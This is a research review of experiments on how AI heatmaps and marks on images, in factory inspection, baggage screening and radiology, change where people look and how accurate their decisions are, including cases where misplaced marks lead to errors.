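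Heatmaps may therefore be useful for checking a model before anyone relies on it. *RoentMod* reports that they have helped to identify visible shortcuts in medical classifiers, though experts had to review large sets of maps to find them. *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025) compared the accuracy and heatmaps of networks trained on eight differently processed versions of the same brain scans to study what the networks had learned. Researchers doing this work can compare many images, change the training data and test their suspicions, but a radiologist with one X-ray and one map can't do any of this. In a randomised study that Chapagai and colleagues cite, explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

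Chapagai and colleagues did not test radiologists, so experienced readers might still catch some errors that enrichment and the margin both miss. They also did not test whether disagreement between Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP could serve as a warning, or try attribution methods designed for transformers. Some samples were small, with only 10 lung lesions and 16 collapsed lungs at Stanford, so the study could have missed a useful signal for either finding.

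## How highlights change where inspectors look

A heatmap affects where the viewer looks, whether or not it explains the AI's verdict. Psychologists have studied this effect since at least the early 1990s, mostly using visual cues such as circles, arrows or boxes on an image that a person has to search. An indirect cue indicates only that the image probably contains a target, while a direct cue marks a place. In *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, Goh (2005) used a simulated baggage check to compare an indirect cue, a green border around the whole X-ray image, with a direct cue, a green circle around the suspicious object.

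In these terms, an AI score alone is an indirect cue, and a heatmap adds a direct one. The direct cue can save time because the person can start with one spot instead of searching the whole image. But if the cue is in the wrong place, the person may examine that spot and neglect the rest of the image, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling.

A wrong verdict can mislead people even without a highlight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested category of suspicion for each mammogram. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. To measure the harm a misplaced highlight does, researchers therefore have to compare a verdict shown with the highlight to the same verdict shown alone.

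### Three decades of marks on images

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reviews studies of marks in radiology, baggage screening, surgery and military terrain search. Accurate marks generally help people find targets. But people can mistake something harmless for a target because it is marked, or conclude that nothing is there because nothing is marked. They often miss a target when the mark is somewhere else.

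The most helpful marks also tend to do the most harm when they are wrong. When people searched landscapes for targets that blended in, they relied more on reliable marks and so made more wrong decisions on the rare occasions when a mark was wrong. In a 1993 experiment with tumours in radiological images, a full circle helped people find a tumour inside it more than a dashed circle or a pair of bars did, but people who saw the full circle were also worse at finding tumours outside it. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) cites a meta-analysis that found a similar pattern among pilots using displays that overlay symbols on their view of the world. Symbols aligned with real objects were particularly helpful, but pilots were worse at noticing events that the display did not show.

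#### Baggage screening

In an experiment by Goh and two colleagues, students searching X-ray images of luggage missed most of the knives that lay away from the mark. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested whether professionals make the same mistake. They analysed results from 99 of the 112 screeners they recruited at an international airport. Simulated software put red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners had to find guns and knives as well as explosives. In some images, the frame surrounded a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag.

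Screeners missed more knives when the software made this kind of mistake. The frame was never meant to mark knives, so it gave screeners no reason to think the bag contained none, but it still interfered with their search. A factory tool trained on one kind of defect might have the same effect on inspectors who must also look for other kinds.

#### Mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, provided the first large body of evidence from working professionals. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004) chose 60 mammogram cases, half with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without. For cancer cases,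 the correct decision was to recall the patient for further tests.

| Software's marks | Cancers | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| None | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. With those six excluded, readers who saw marks still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers who didn't (33% compared with 54%), and fewer of the cancers with marks only elsewhere (55% compared with 67%).

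However, the readers with marks did worse even when the marks were right, although the difference was not statistically significant. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The gap for misplaced marks (13 points) is not much larger than the gap for correct ones (9 points), so the study is better evidence about missing marks than about misplaced ones. Readers had good reason to trust a lack of marks, because they had used the software in an earlier trial where it missed about three cancers in ten, and nobody told them that it would miss two in three this time.

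In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) later avoided the problem of comparing different people by using data from that earlier trial, in which 50 readers had seen every case both with and without marks. The trial had found no significant overall effect. But on the 45 less obvious cancers, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge a cancerous area suspicious if it was correctly marked, and 3.7 points less likely if it was not, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. A false mark also made readers 4.9 points more likely to judge a harmless area suspicious.

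About 13.5% of the decisions to recall a patient with cancer rested on the wrong part of the image. These would count as successes in a study that measures only recalls. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed the same trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and concluded that the software's marks helped readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal cases but hindered those who were better at it.

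### The chocolate-mould experiments

Most of this research compared inspection with marks to inspection without any aid. Müller and colleagues instead compared a verdict alone with the same verdict plus a mark. They also separated five kinds of AI outcome that earlier studies had often combined into a single accuracy figure.

The task simulated quality control in a chocolate factory. In each trial, participants saw a photograph of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars in three rows and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each photograph, a message gave the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". Participants saw only this message in half of the AI trials, while in the other half a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". Thirty people from a university's participant pool took part in each experiment, and nobody told them how accurate the AI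 was.

The researchers set the verdicts and positioned the boxes themselves instead of using a real AI, which let them control how often each kind of mistake occurred. They chose boxes over heatmaps because a box doesn't cover the fault and can stay the same size for every fault.

Two thirds of the moulds were faulty. The researchers counted the AI as correct in 70% of trials. They treated a right verdict with a misplaced box as an error, so the verdict alone was right more often, in 80% of trials. When a box appeared, it was on a fault 70% of the time. The table shows the percentage of participants' decisions that were wrong.

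| AI outcome | Share of trials | Exp. 1, verdict only | Exp. 1, with box | Exp. 2, verdict only | Exp. 2, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault found and correctly marked | 46.7% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault found, box misplaced | 10% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed, no box | 10% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Sound mould passed, no box | 23.3% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
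| False alarm, box on sound chocolate | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

In both experiments, only the first two rows show a statistically significant difference in errors. Correct boxes prevented most errors, but misplaced boxes caused many. Across all trials, boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second, because correct boxes were more than four times as common as misplaced ones. The reduction would be smaller if boxes were misplaced more often.

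In the second experiment, which was harder and more tightly controlled, the benefit of a correct box and the harm from a misplaced one both more than doubled. The faults in the first experiment had ranged from air bubbles, which participants misjudged in 4.1% of cases, to fractures, which they misjudged in 45.3%, and uneven lighting had made some faults harder to see. The second used only fractures, and the researchers built the mould from 81 copies of one bar so that the lighting was the same everywhere. They also increased the AI trials from 90 to 150 in each half. They removed the option to look at an intact mould for comparison, as well as some extra trials without AI, which might have encouraged people to rely on themselves.

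#### Why a right verdict led to a wrong decision

On trials with a misplaced box, the AI had correctly called the mould faulty, so a participant who accepted every verdict would have made no mistakes. But many participants looked at the box, saw intact chocolate and decided that the AI was wrong.

This is the kind of checking that heatmaps are supposed to allow, and it worked well for false alarms. In the second experiment, boxes on sound moulds made people a second faster without increasing errors. But an empty box was just as likely to appear on a faulty mould as on a sound one, so it was evidence only that the mark was wrong, not that the mould was sound.

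Misplaced boxes did about as much harm as the AI missing the fault entirely. In the second experiment, with boxes available, the error rate was 54.1% when the box was misplaced and 50.9% when the AI missed the fault. A misplaced box in effect cancelled the benefit of the AI's correct verdict. Müller and colleagues conclude that showing no mark may sometimes be better than showing one from a poor explanation method.

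Unlike the mammogram readers, participants were no more likely to call a harmless area a fault when a box marked it, probably because any irregularity in these moulds was a fault and they only had to notice it. A radiologist must also decide whether a marked shadow is a tumour or a rib.

### What people looked at

An eye tracker recorded where participants looked. The table covers trials with a misplaced box and the matching trials with the verdict alone.

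| Measure | Exp. 1, verdict only | Exp. 1, misplaced box | Exp. 2, verdict only | Exp. 2, misplaced box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent searching the rest of the mould | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Trials in which people looked at the fault | 85.8% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 53.6% |

People spent less time searching but did not answer significantly faster, because they also spent time examining the empty box. When the box was correct, people looked at the fault more often than when they saw only the verdict (98.4% compared with 85.6% in the first experiment).

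Most of the extra errors seem to have come from people not looking at the fault, rather than seeing it and dismissing it. In the first experiment, misplaced boxes reduced the share of trials in which people looked at the fault by 10.3 percentage points and increased errors by 10.2 points. In the second, looking fell by 21.3 points and errors rose by 24.8. These are averages, so they can't show what happened in each trial.

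Radiologists often look at a lesion and still miss it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a study of lung nodules in which radiologists failed to look near the nodule in only about 30% of their errors. In another 25%, they looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, which the researchers took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, they looked for longer but made the wrong decision. Marks from detection software may affect those decisions too. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants mistook cancers for benign masses more often when the software's mark was wrong.

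#### Differences between individuals

Participants varied widely around these averages. When the box was misplaced, a few hardly searched the rest of the mould, a few searched it extensively, and the others fell in between. In the second experiment, the error rate on these trials averaged 54.1%, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points, and individual rates covered almost the whole possible range. The same heatmap could therefore have little effect on one factory inspector and badly mislead another.

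Müller and colleagues see little sign of overreliance, since participants checked the boxes and often rejected the AI's verdict. But overreliance also includes stopping a search because of a highlight, and the shorter search times are consistent with that. A shorter search may still be reasonable if the time saved outweighs the harm from missed defects, as it might on a line where the marks are almost always right.

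These effects may be larger or smaller on a real production line. The participants were not inspectors, and two thirds of the moulds were faulty, compared with about one board in a hundred at the Siemens plant in Rastatt. Every box was small and sharply outlined. A broad, blurry heatmap might narrow people's search less, but it might also help them less when it is right. Each faulty mould had only one fault, whereas real products can have several. In another experiment by Müller and other colleagues, a small group of participants stopped looking for more faults once the AI had highlighted one.

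### Eye tracking with radiologists

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026; same results in an October 2025 preprint), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. A simulated AI boxed the lesion in 96 of those 120, showed no box in 12 and boxed the wrong place in 12. It also marked harmless structures in 12 of the 60 X-rays without a lesion.

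When the box was correct, the radiologists' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each X-ray and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. However, every radiologist read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have been slower and more thorough at first because the set-up was new.

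The main analysis included only correct boxes, but one can calculate the results for misplaced boxes from the published accuracy figures. Of the 12 lesions with misplaced boxes, one radiologist found nine when the boxes were shown and seven when they weren't. Another found six in each session. The third found eight without boxes and none with them. This third radiologist also read the fastest and agreed with the AI in 94.6% of all cases. Three radiologists and 12 X-rays are too few to estimate a typical effect, but the results show that a trained radiologist can be as vulnerable to misplaced marks as the participants in the chocolate experiments.

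Two larger studies used mammograms and commercial AI. In one of them, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI support, they looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and spent longer on the lesion (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Their AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, with no significant change in reading time. So radiologists can search less of the image and still make better decisions if the AI is usually right. But the study compared AI support with no AI at all, so the suspicion scores, rather than the highlights, may have produced some of the improvement. Cancer is also far rarer in real screening, and the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe warns, in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), that people miss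 more targets when targets are rare.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, focused on the AI's mistakes. Ten readers from the British screening programme read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The order of the sessions is unlikely to explain the fall, because having seen the cases before should have helped the readers. With AI, they also moved their eyes to new points slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, so the lack of an AI mark probably also influenced how they judged what they saw.

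False marks had the opposite effect from what the older mammography research would suggest. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked this case without AI, but only two did with it. Familiarity with the cases could also explain some of the improvement.

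### Later marks and stronger warnings

Software can avoid influencing an inspector's first search by showing its marks afterwards. In an experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, some participants saw the marks along with the mammogram, while others searched without them first, then saw the marks and confirmed or changed their answer. The second group missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. However, they missed 11% of correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% for people who saw the marks from the start. This result supports the restriction on VisiRad XR, which is allowed to show its marks only after the physician's first interpretation. The best choice for a particular product depends on how often its marks are wrong.

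Strong warnings can also help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that telling participants about the software's drawbacks made no difference, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced their overreliance on it.

Knowing about the problem still doesn't fully protect inspectors from it. Huegli and colleagues had told their airport screeners that a frame could appear on a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere, and had given them 66 practice images with feedback. The researchers suggest clearer instructions on what to do after an alarm, or sending every bag with an alarm straight to a second inspection so that the first screener doesn't have to judge whether the mark is right.

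## Experiments on decisions made with heatmaps

The chocolate-mould experiments used a simulated AI and participants who were not inspectors. A real AI makes its own mistakes and often produces blurry heatmaps, and an experienced inspector may handle both better or worse than a student would. Testing whether heatmaps help at work therefore requires working professionals, a real AI, and a control group that sees only the AI's score.

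Many studies lack that control group. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), for example, doctors looked at 20 chest X-rays, first plain and then with an AI's annotation, and said whether they would order a CT scan. This design can measure the effect of the whole product but not of the mark alone. Senoner and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments with experts and realistic tasks. Some had compared AI plus an explanation with no AI, while others had used marks drawn by people instead of real heatmaps or had designs that could not isolate the effect of the explanation.

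### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues designed their two experiments to avoid these problems. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned each participant to see the AI's score either alone or with a heatmap. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

In the summer of 2021, 56 Siemens employees, everyone available on one shift, took part in the factory experiment. Each had at most 35 minutes to judge 200 circuit boards, with a photograph of a faultless board for comparison. The researchers excluded six who did not finish in time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had worked for 13.8 years on average. In the radiology experiment, in early 2024, 113 American radiologists each judged 50 chest X-rays through a website. They had been in the profession for 13.5 years on average.

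| | Workers, score only | Workers, with map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Sound cases cleared | 95.2% | 99.6% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
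| Average time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

Specificity, in the third row, can be calculated from the two rows above it because balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For workers who saw only the score, specificity is 2 × 88.6 − 82.0 = 95.2%.

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy for both the workers and the radiologists without slowing them down. The standard errors imply a true gain of roughly 3 to 12 percentage points for the workers and 1 to 8 for the radiologists.

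The heatmap helped workers both miss fewer defects and raise fewer false alarms, but it helped radiologists only with false alarms. Workers with only the score missed an average of five of the 28 defective boards and rejected eight of the 172 sound ones. Those with the heatmap missed two and rejected fewer than one. Radiologists in both groups missed an average of less than one of the seven lesions, but those with the heatmap reported a lesion in about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays instead of 14. After seeing the results, Senoner and colleagues attributed the unchanged detection rate to radiologists' caution, since they report doubtful cases anyway because a missed lesion is more serious than a false alarm.

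### Were people better than the software alone?

People who saw only the score did worse than the software alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. People with heatmaps did slightly better than the software in both tasks, and 19 of the 26 workers who had heatmaps (73.1%) individually outperformed it.

For the radiologists, this result depends on the measure. The software misjudged five of the 50 X-rays, while radiologists with heatmaps misjudged 10 or 11. The radiologists still scored higher on balanced accuracy, which counts a lesion about six times as much as a clear X-ray, because they found 6.3 of the seven lesions on average and the software found five. A hospital mainly concerned about unnecessary CT scans might prefer the software's results.

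Neither experiment included a group without AI, so they can't show whether the score itself helped.

### Following correct outputs and overruling wrong ones

Participants could make a mistake in two ways, by overruling the software when it was right or by accepting its output when it was wrong:

mistakes = (correct outputs × share overruled) + (wrong outputs × share accepted)

The published detection rates imply that the software made five mistakes in each task (two missed faults and three false alarms) and gave 195 correct outputs for the boards and 45 for the X-rays. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the average number of mistakes per participant.

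| Mistakes per participant | Workers, score only | Workers, with map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruled a correct output | 12.7 | 2.7 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Accepted a wrong output | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 13.4 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 10.5 |

In both jobs, nearly all of the improvement came from following the software when it was right. Workers with heatmaps made about 10.5 fewer mistakes each, 9.9 of them in cases where the software was right. They also corrected about 0.5 more of the software's mistakes each. Even if these were all missed defects, which count more in balanced accuracy, they would explain less than one of the 7.7 points gained.

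The radiologists' whole gain came from following correct outputs, and they accepted slightly more wrong ones.

Each group's overruling rate is based on only five AI mistakes, so the contrast between the groups is much less informative than the percentages suggest. The workers' rate rose by 10.5 points, or about one more corrected board for every two workers. The radiologists' rate fell by 6.9 points, or about one more accepted mistake for every three radiologists. The workers' difference was statistically significant, so other workers would probably react in the same way to the same five boards, but the test can't show how they would react to different mistakes by the AI. A single unusually easy or difficult image could change the average rate by up to 20 points.

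If the contrast is real, differences between the two jobs could explain it. A worker can compare the highlighted component with the same component on the faultless board and see at once that nothing is wrong. A radiologist has no faultless image of the patient to compare against, and harmless shadows can look like a nodule. The radiologists' heatmap may also have given them little useful information, since Chapagai and colleagues found that a map's plausibility barely separated correct flags from false alarms.

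The published averages also put a lower limit on how many false alarms the radiologists accepted. With heatmaps, they found 6.3 lesions on average, so they must have found at least 1.3 of the two that the software had missed. They overruled about 2.5 of its five mistakes, so at most 1.2 of those were among the three false alarms. They therefore accepted at least 60% of the false alarms, even though a highlight on healthy tissue should have warned them. Radiologists without heatmaps accepted at least 48%.

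A similar calculation suggests that the workers made the opposite kind of mistake. Workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all of the software's mistakes but still missed about two defective boards each, so most of the boards they missed must have been ones the software had correctly flagged. They approved about 7% of such boards, while workers who saw only the score approved at least 17%. Misplaced highlights may have caused some of the heatmap group's errors, as they did in the chocolate-mould experiments, but some of the faults may have been hard to see.

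### Better checking or more trust

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help because experts could check them against their own knowledge. But the software was right so often that anything that made people agree with it more often would also have improved their results. A worker who accepted every output would have reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, well above the average for workers who saw only the score.

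The radiologists followed more of the software's outputs, right or wrong, which greater trust alone could explain. The workers followed more correct outputs and overruled more wrong ones, which is consistent with better checking, though the evidence on wrong outputs comes from only five boards. A third group, shown convincing heatmaps unrelated to the image, could help to separate the two explanations.

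The researchers repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no experience of the work. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and their detection rate by 11.3 points. The gains for the Siemens workers were similar, at 7.7 and 11.0 points. The benefit doesn't seem to require much expert knowledge. People may only have needed to know which component to compare with the photograph.

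How much a heatmap helps also depends on how often the AI is right. In the radiologists' experiment, it made people 9.7 points more likely to follow a correct output and 6.9 points more likely to accept a wrong one. If those rates stayed the same, heatmaps would reduce mistakes overall as long as more than 42% of outputs were correct:

c × 9.7 > (1 − c) × 6.9, so c > 0.42

An AI that reads mostly clear X-rays will easily pass that level, but the share of correct outputs can be much lower among the X-rays it flags. In the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, only 34% to 53% of flags were correct. The comparison is rough, because the rates of 9.7 and 6.9 points combine flagged and cleared X-rays, and the 6.9 comes from five images. Still, a heatmap that helps overall might do little good, or even harm, for the patients the AI flags.

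### Clinicians and a biased model

Five mistakes are too few to show whether heatmaps protect people from a bad AI. In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this directly by including models they had trained to be biased.

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each received short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, they first assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. A standard model supplied the predictions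 for three of these six patients and a biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
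| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so heatmaps might have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. For the standard model, they added 1.5 points, which may also be chance because the confidence intervals for the gains with heatmaps (2.0 to 6.9) and without them (0.5 to 5.2) overlap widely.

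The biased models' heatmaps should have been easy to recognise as wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density in the collarbones and spine, and left the lungs largely unmarked. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such maps and disregard the predictions.

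Clinicians who saw highlighted bones accepted a wrong verdict, whereas people in the chocolate-mould experiments who saw intact chocolate in the box rejected a correct one. Anyone can see that a chocolate bar is intact, but clinicians may not know whether a highlight on the spine means that the model has ignored the lungs, or they may assume that it has found something too subtle for people to see. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased, so some may have had no reason to treat a strange heatmap as a warning.

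The participants were also not radiologists, and each saw only three predictions from biased models, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. However, the test favoured heatmaps in one respect, because the ones shown were much more obviously wrong than the heatmap of a typical false alarm. Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing biased predictions reduced the clinicians' trust in the AI, which could explain why heatmaps helped less here than in their own experiments. The tasks also differed, and a clinician who already knows a patient's symptoms and blood results may gain less from a mark on the X-ray than someone who has only the image.

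### Boxes compared with example images

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that heatmaps may be a poor way to explain a model and that text might work better. A 2022 experiment led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested another alternative, an example image, against boxes on the X-ray. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the AI's diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease and was told that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it.

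The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 were specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each judged eight chest X-rays with AI advice that was correct for six and wrong for two. They had to open each X-ray before seeing the advice, so the boxes couldn't influence their first look. The AI was simulated. Three radiologists had prepared the boxes and chosen the example images, so the study tested carefully placed marks rather than the output of a real attribution method.

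| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on correct advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes were better than example images when the advice was correct. The benefit was large for a rib fracture, which is easy to overlook. With boxes, 64% of physicians diagnosed it correctly, compared with 46% with an example image. When the advice was wrong, the two did not differ statistically significantly, but the experiment included only 429 such judgments, too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

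Physicians' accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was correct than on the type of explanation. On the same eight X-rays, accuracy was about 60 to 70 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong. Every group received advice, so some of those errors might have occurred anyway, but neither kind of explanation enabled most physicians to reject a wrong diagnosis.

The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the AI, and interpreted faster agreement as a sign that physicians trusted the advice without checking it. Physicians agreed faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet they didn't rate the advice as significantly more useful with boxes than with example images, so the type of explanation apparently influenced them without their noticing. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask users whether a heatmap helps them.

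The effect of boxes also depended on the AI's displayed confidence, which the researchers had chosen at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, boxes clearly helped radiologists only if the displayed confidence was low, and the other physicians only if it was high. Radiologists may have taken low confidence as a cue to examine the marked area themselves, while the others may have relied on the AI's confidence.

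In the experiment, boxes worked better than example images when the AI was right. No group saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much boxes help compared with no explanation.

### A misplaced map beside a correct verdict

In an October 2026 study of breast ultrasound, experienced radiologists rejected a correct AI diagnosis that came with a heatmap they considered misplaced. Zhong, Wang and colleagues asked eight radiologists to judge 300 cases without AI and again more than two weeks later with it (*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*). The AI display included a heatmap (a class activation map), a probability of cancer and the three most likely grades on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is.

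With the AI, the radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 67.9% to 74.0%, while specificity hardly changed (83.0% to 83.6%). The AI alone had higher sensitivity (84.6%) but lower specificity (70.8%), so the radiologists must have rejected some of its correct warnings. Because they saw all three parts of the display together, the study can't show how much the heatmap contributed to the rise in sensitivity or to these rejections.

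The radiologists also judged how well each heatmap covered the lesion. Zhong and colleagues describe several disputed cases in detail, including the following.

| AI verdict | Was the AI right? | Readers who thought the map was misplaced | What the readers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Yes | 7 of 8 | Seven kept their diagnosis of benign, and one changed to malignant |
| Malignant | No | 6 of 8 | Six kept their diagnosis of benign, and two changed to malignant |
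| Malignant | Yes | 8 of 8 | All four junior readers changed from benign to malignant |
| Benign | Yes | 8 of 8 | Three senior readers changed from malignant to benign |
| Benign | Yes | None | Five kept their diagnosis of malignant |

In the first case, seven of the eight radiologists missed a cancer that the AI had detected. If they rejected the AI's result because of the heatmap, they made the same mistake as the people who found nothing in the box marked on a faulty chocolate mould.

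A radiologist who always rejected verdicts with misplaced maps would have been wrong in the first case but right in the second, where six readers avoided a false diagnosis of cancer.

However, readers didn't consistently follow any such rule. In the third and fourth cases, all eight thought the heatmap was misplaced, but several changed their diagnosis to match the AI's. In the last case, all eight approved of the heatmap, but most rejected the AI's correct diagnosis. They may have relied more on the probability, the suggested grades or their own reading of the ultrasound.

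Zhong and colleagues write that readers changed their BI-RADS grades only when they considered the heatmap relevant, and suggest that this could protect against blind reliance on the AI. But in their third example, three junior readers raised their grades despite judging the map misplaced. In the appendix, the researchers claim only that few changes occurred with poorly rated maps. Readers rated more than 70% of the heatmaps as covering at least half of the lesion, so this could be true even if they ignored the heatmaps. The examples also can't show how often a misplaced map leads readers to reject a correct diagnosis, because the researchers selected them for illustration.

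### A review of 68 user studies

The mixed results of these experiments are typical of research on heatmaps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. All tested how attribution maps of real neural networks affected people's performance, not their opinions of the maps. Müller also led the chocolate-mould experiments, which would not have qualified for the review because their AI was simulated.

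Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who had a map with people who had none. Their results were:

- a benefit in 26 studies (55.3%);
- no effect in 33 (70.2%);
- a cost, such as lower accuracy or slower work, in 14 (29.8%).

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and no effect or a negative effect in another. They also don't reflect the size of the effects. A study with a large overall benefit and a small negative effect in one condition counts once under each heading, so Müller warns against reading too much into the totals.

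The participants' task explains more of the variation. In slightly more than half of the studies, participants answered questions about the AI, such as whether it had learned a bias. In most of the others, they made decisions about the image, as inspectors and radiologists do.

| Task | Example | Did maps help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bias or fault in an AI | Reporting that a classifier relies on irrelevant features | Usually |
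| Learning to tell similar categories apart | Practising on images with maps as feedback, then taking a test without them | Consistently, in a few studies |
| Understanding why an AI confuses two categories | Predicting which of two similar foxes it will name | No |
| Classifying everyday objects | Deciding whether a label fits a photograph | No convincing evidence |
| Classifying difficult or specialist images | Judging medical images or sonar images of mines | Usually not |
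| Choosing a chess move | Seeing which squares matter | One type of map helped and two did harm |

These results agree with the earlier evidence that heatmaps can help developers find shortcuts in a model, even if they do little to help a doctor assess an individual patient.

The maps had limits even for finding biases. In two studies, participants who saw heatmaps became less willing to recommend a biased AI but did not reject it completely. Interviews with professional developers suggested that a few striking maps could lead them to settle on one problem and stop looking for others.

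Müller also found that the benefit depended on the task and on whether the AI was right. When people had to assess the AI, maps usually helped most with its mistakes, but when they had to judge the image, maps helped only if the AI was correct. The later results for radiologists at least partly fit this pattern, because their whole gain came from correct outputs. The danger is that a map makes a wrong output more persuasive. In one medical study in the review, maps led experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

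Müller's review provides limited evidence about professionals, because at least 62% of the studies used laypeople, usually recruited online, and only six used experts in the subject of the images. Just over half of the studies reported a statistical analysis of performance. Müller searched the literature in February 2024, too early to include the radiologist experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which was just starting.

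The large gain at Siemens still seems to conflict with the review's finding that maps rarely help people classify images. Müller's discussion of the chess study suggests that maps can help when the main question is where something is, which could explain the difference. A worker with about ten seconds to find one missing component on a crowded circuit board mainly needs to know where to look, and can then check that spot against a photograph of a faultless board. A radiologist who has already noticed a faint shadow needs to know whether it is a lesion, and can't tell that from a heatmap over the shadow.

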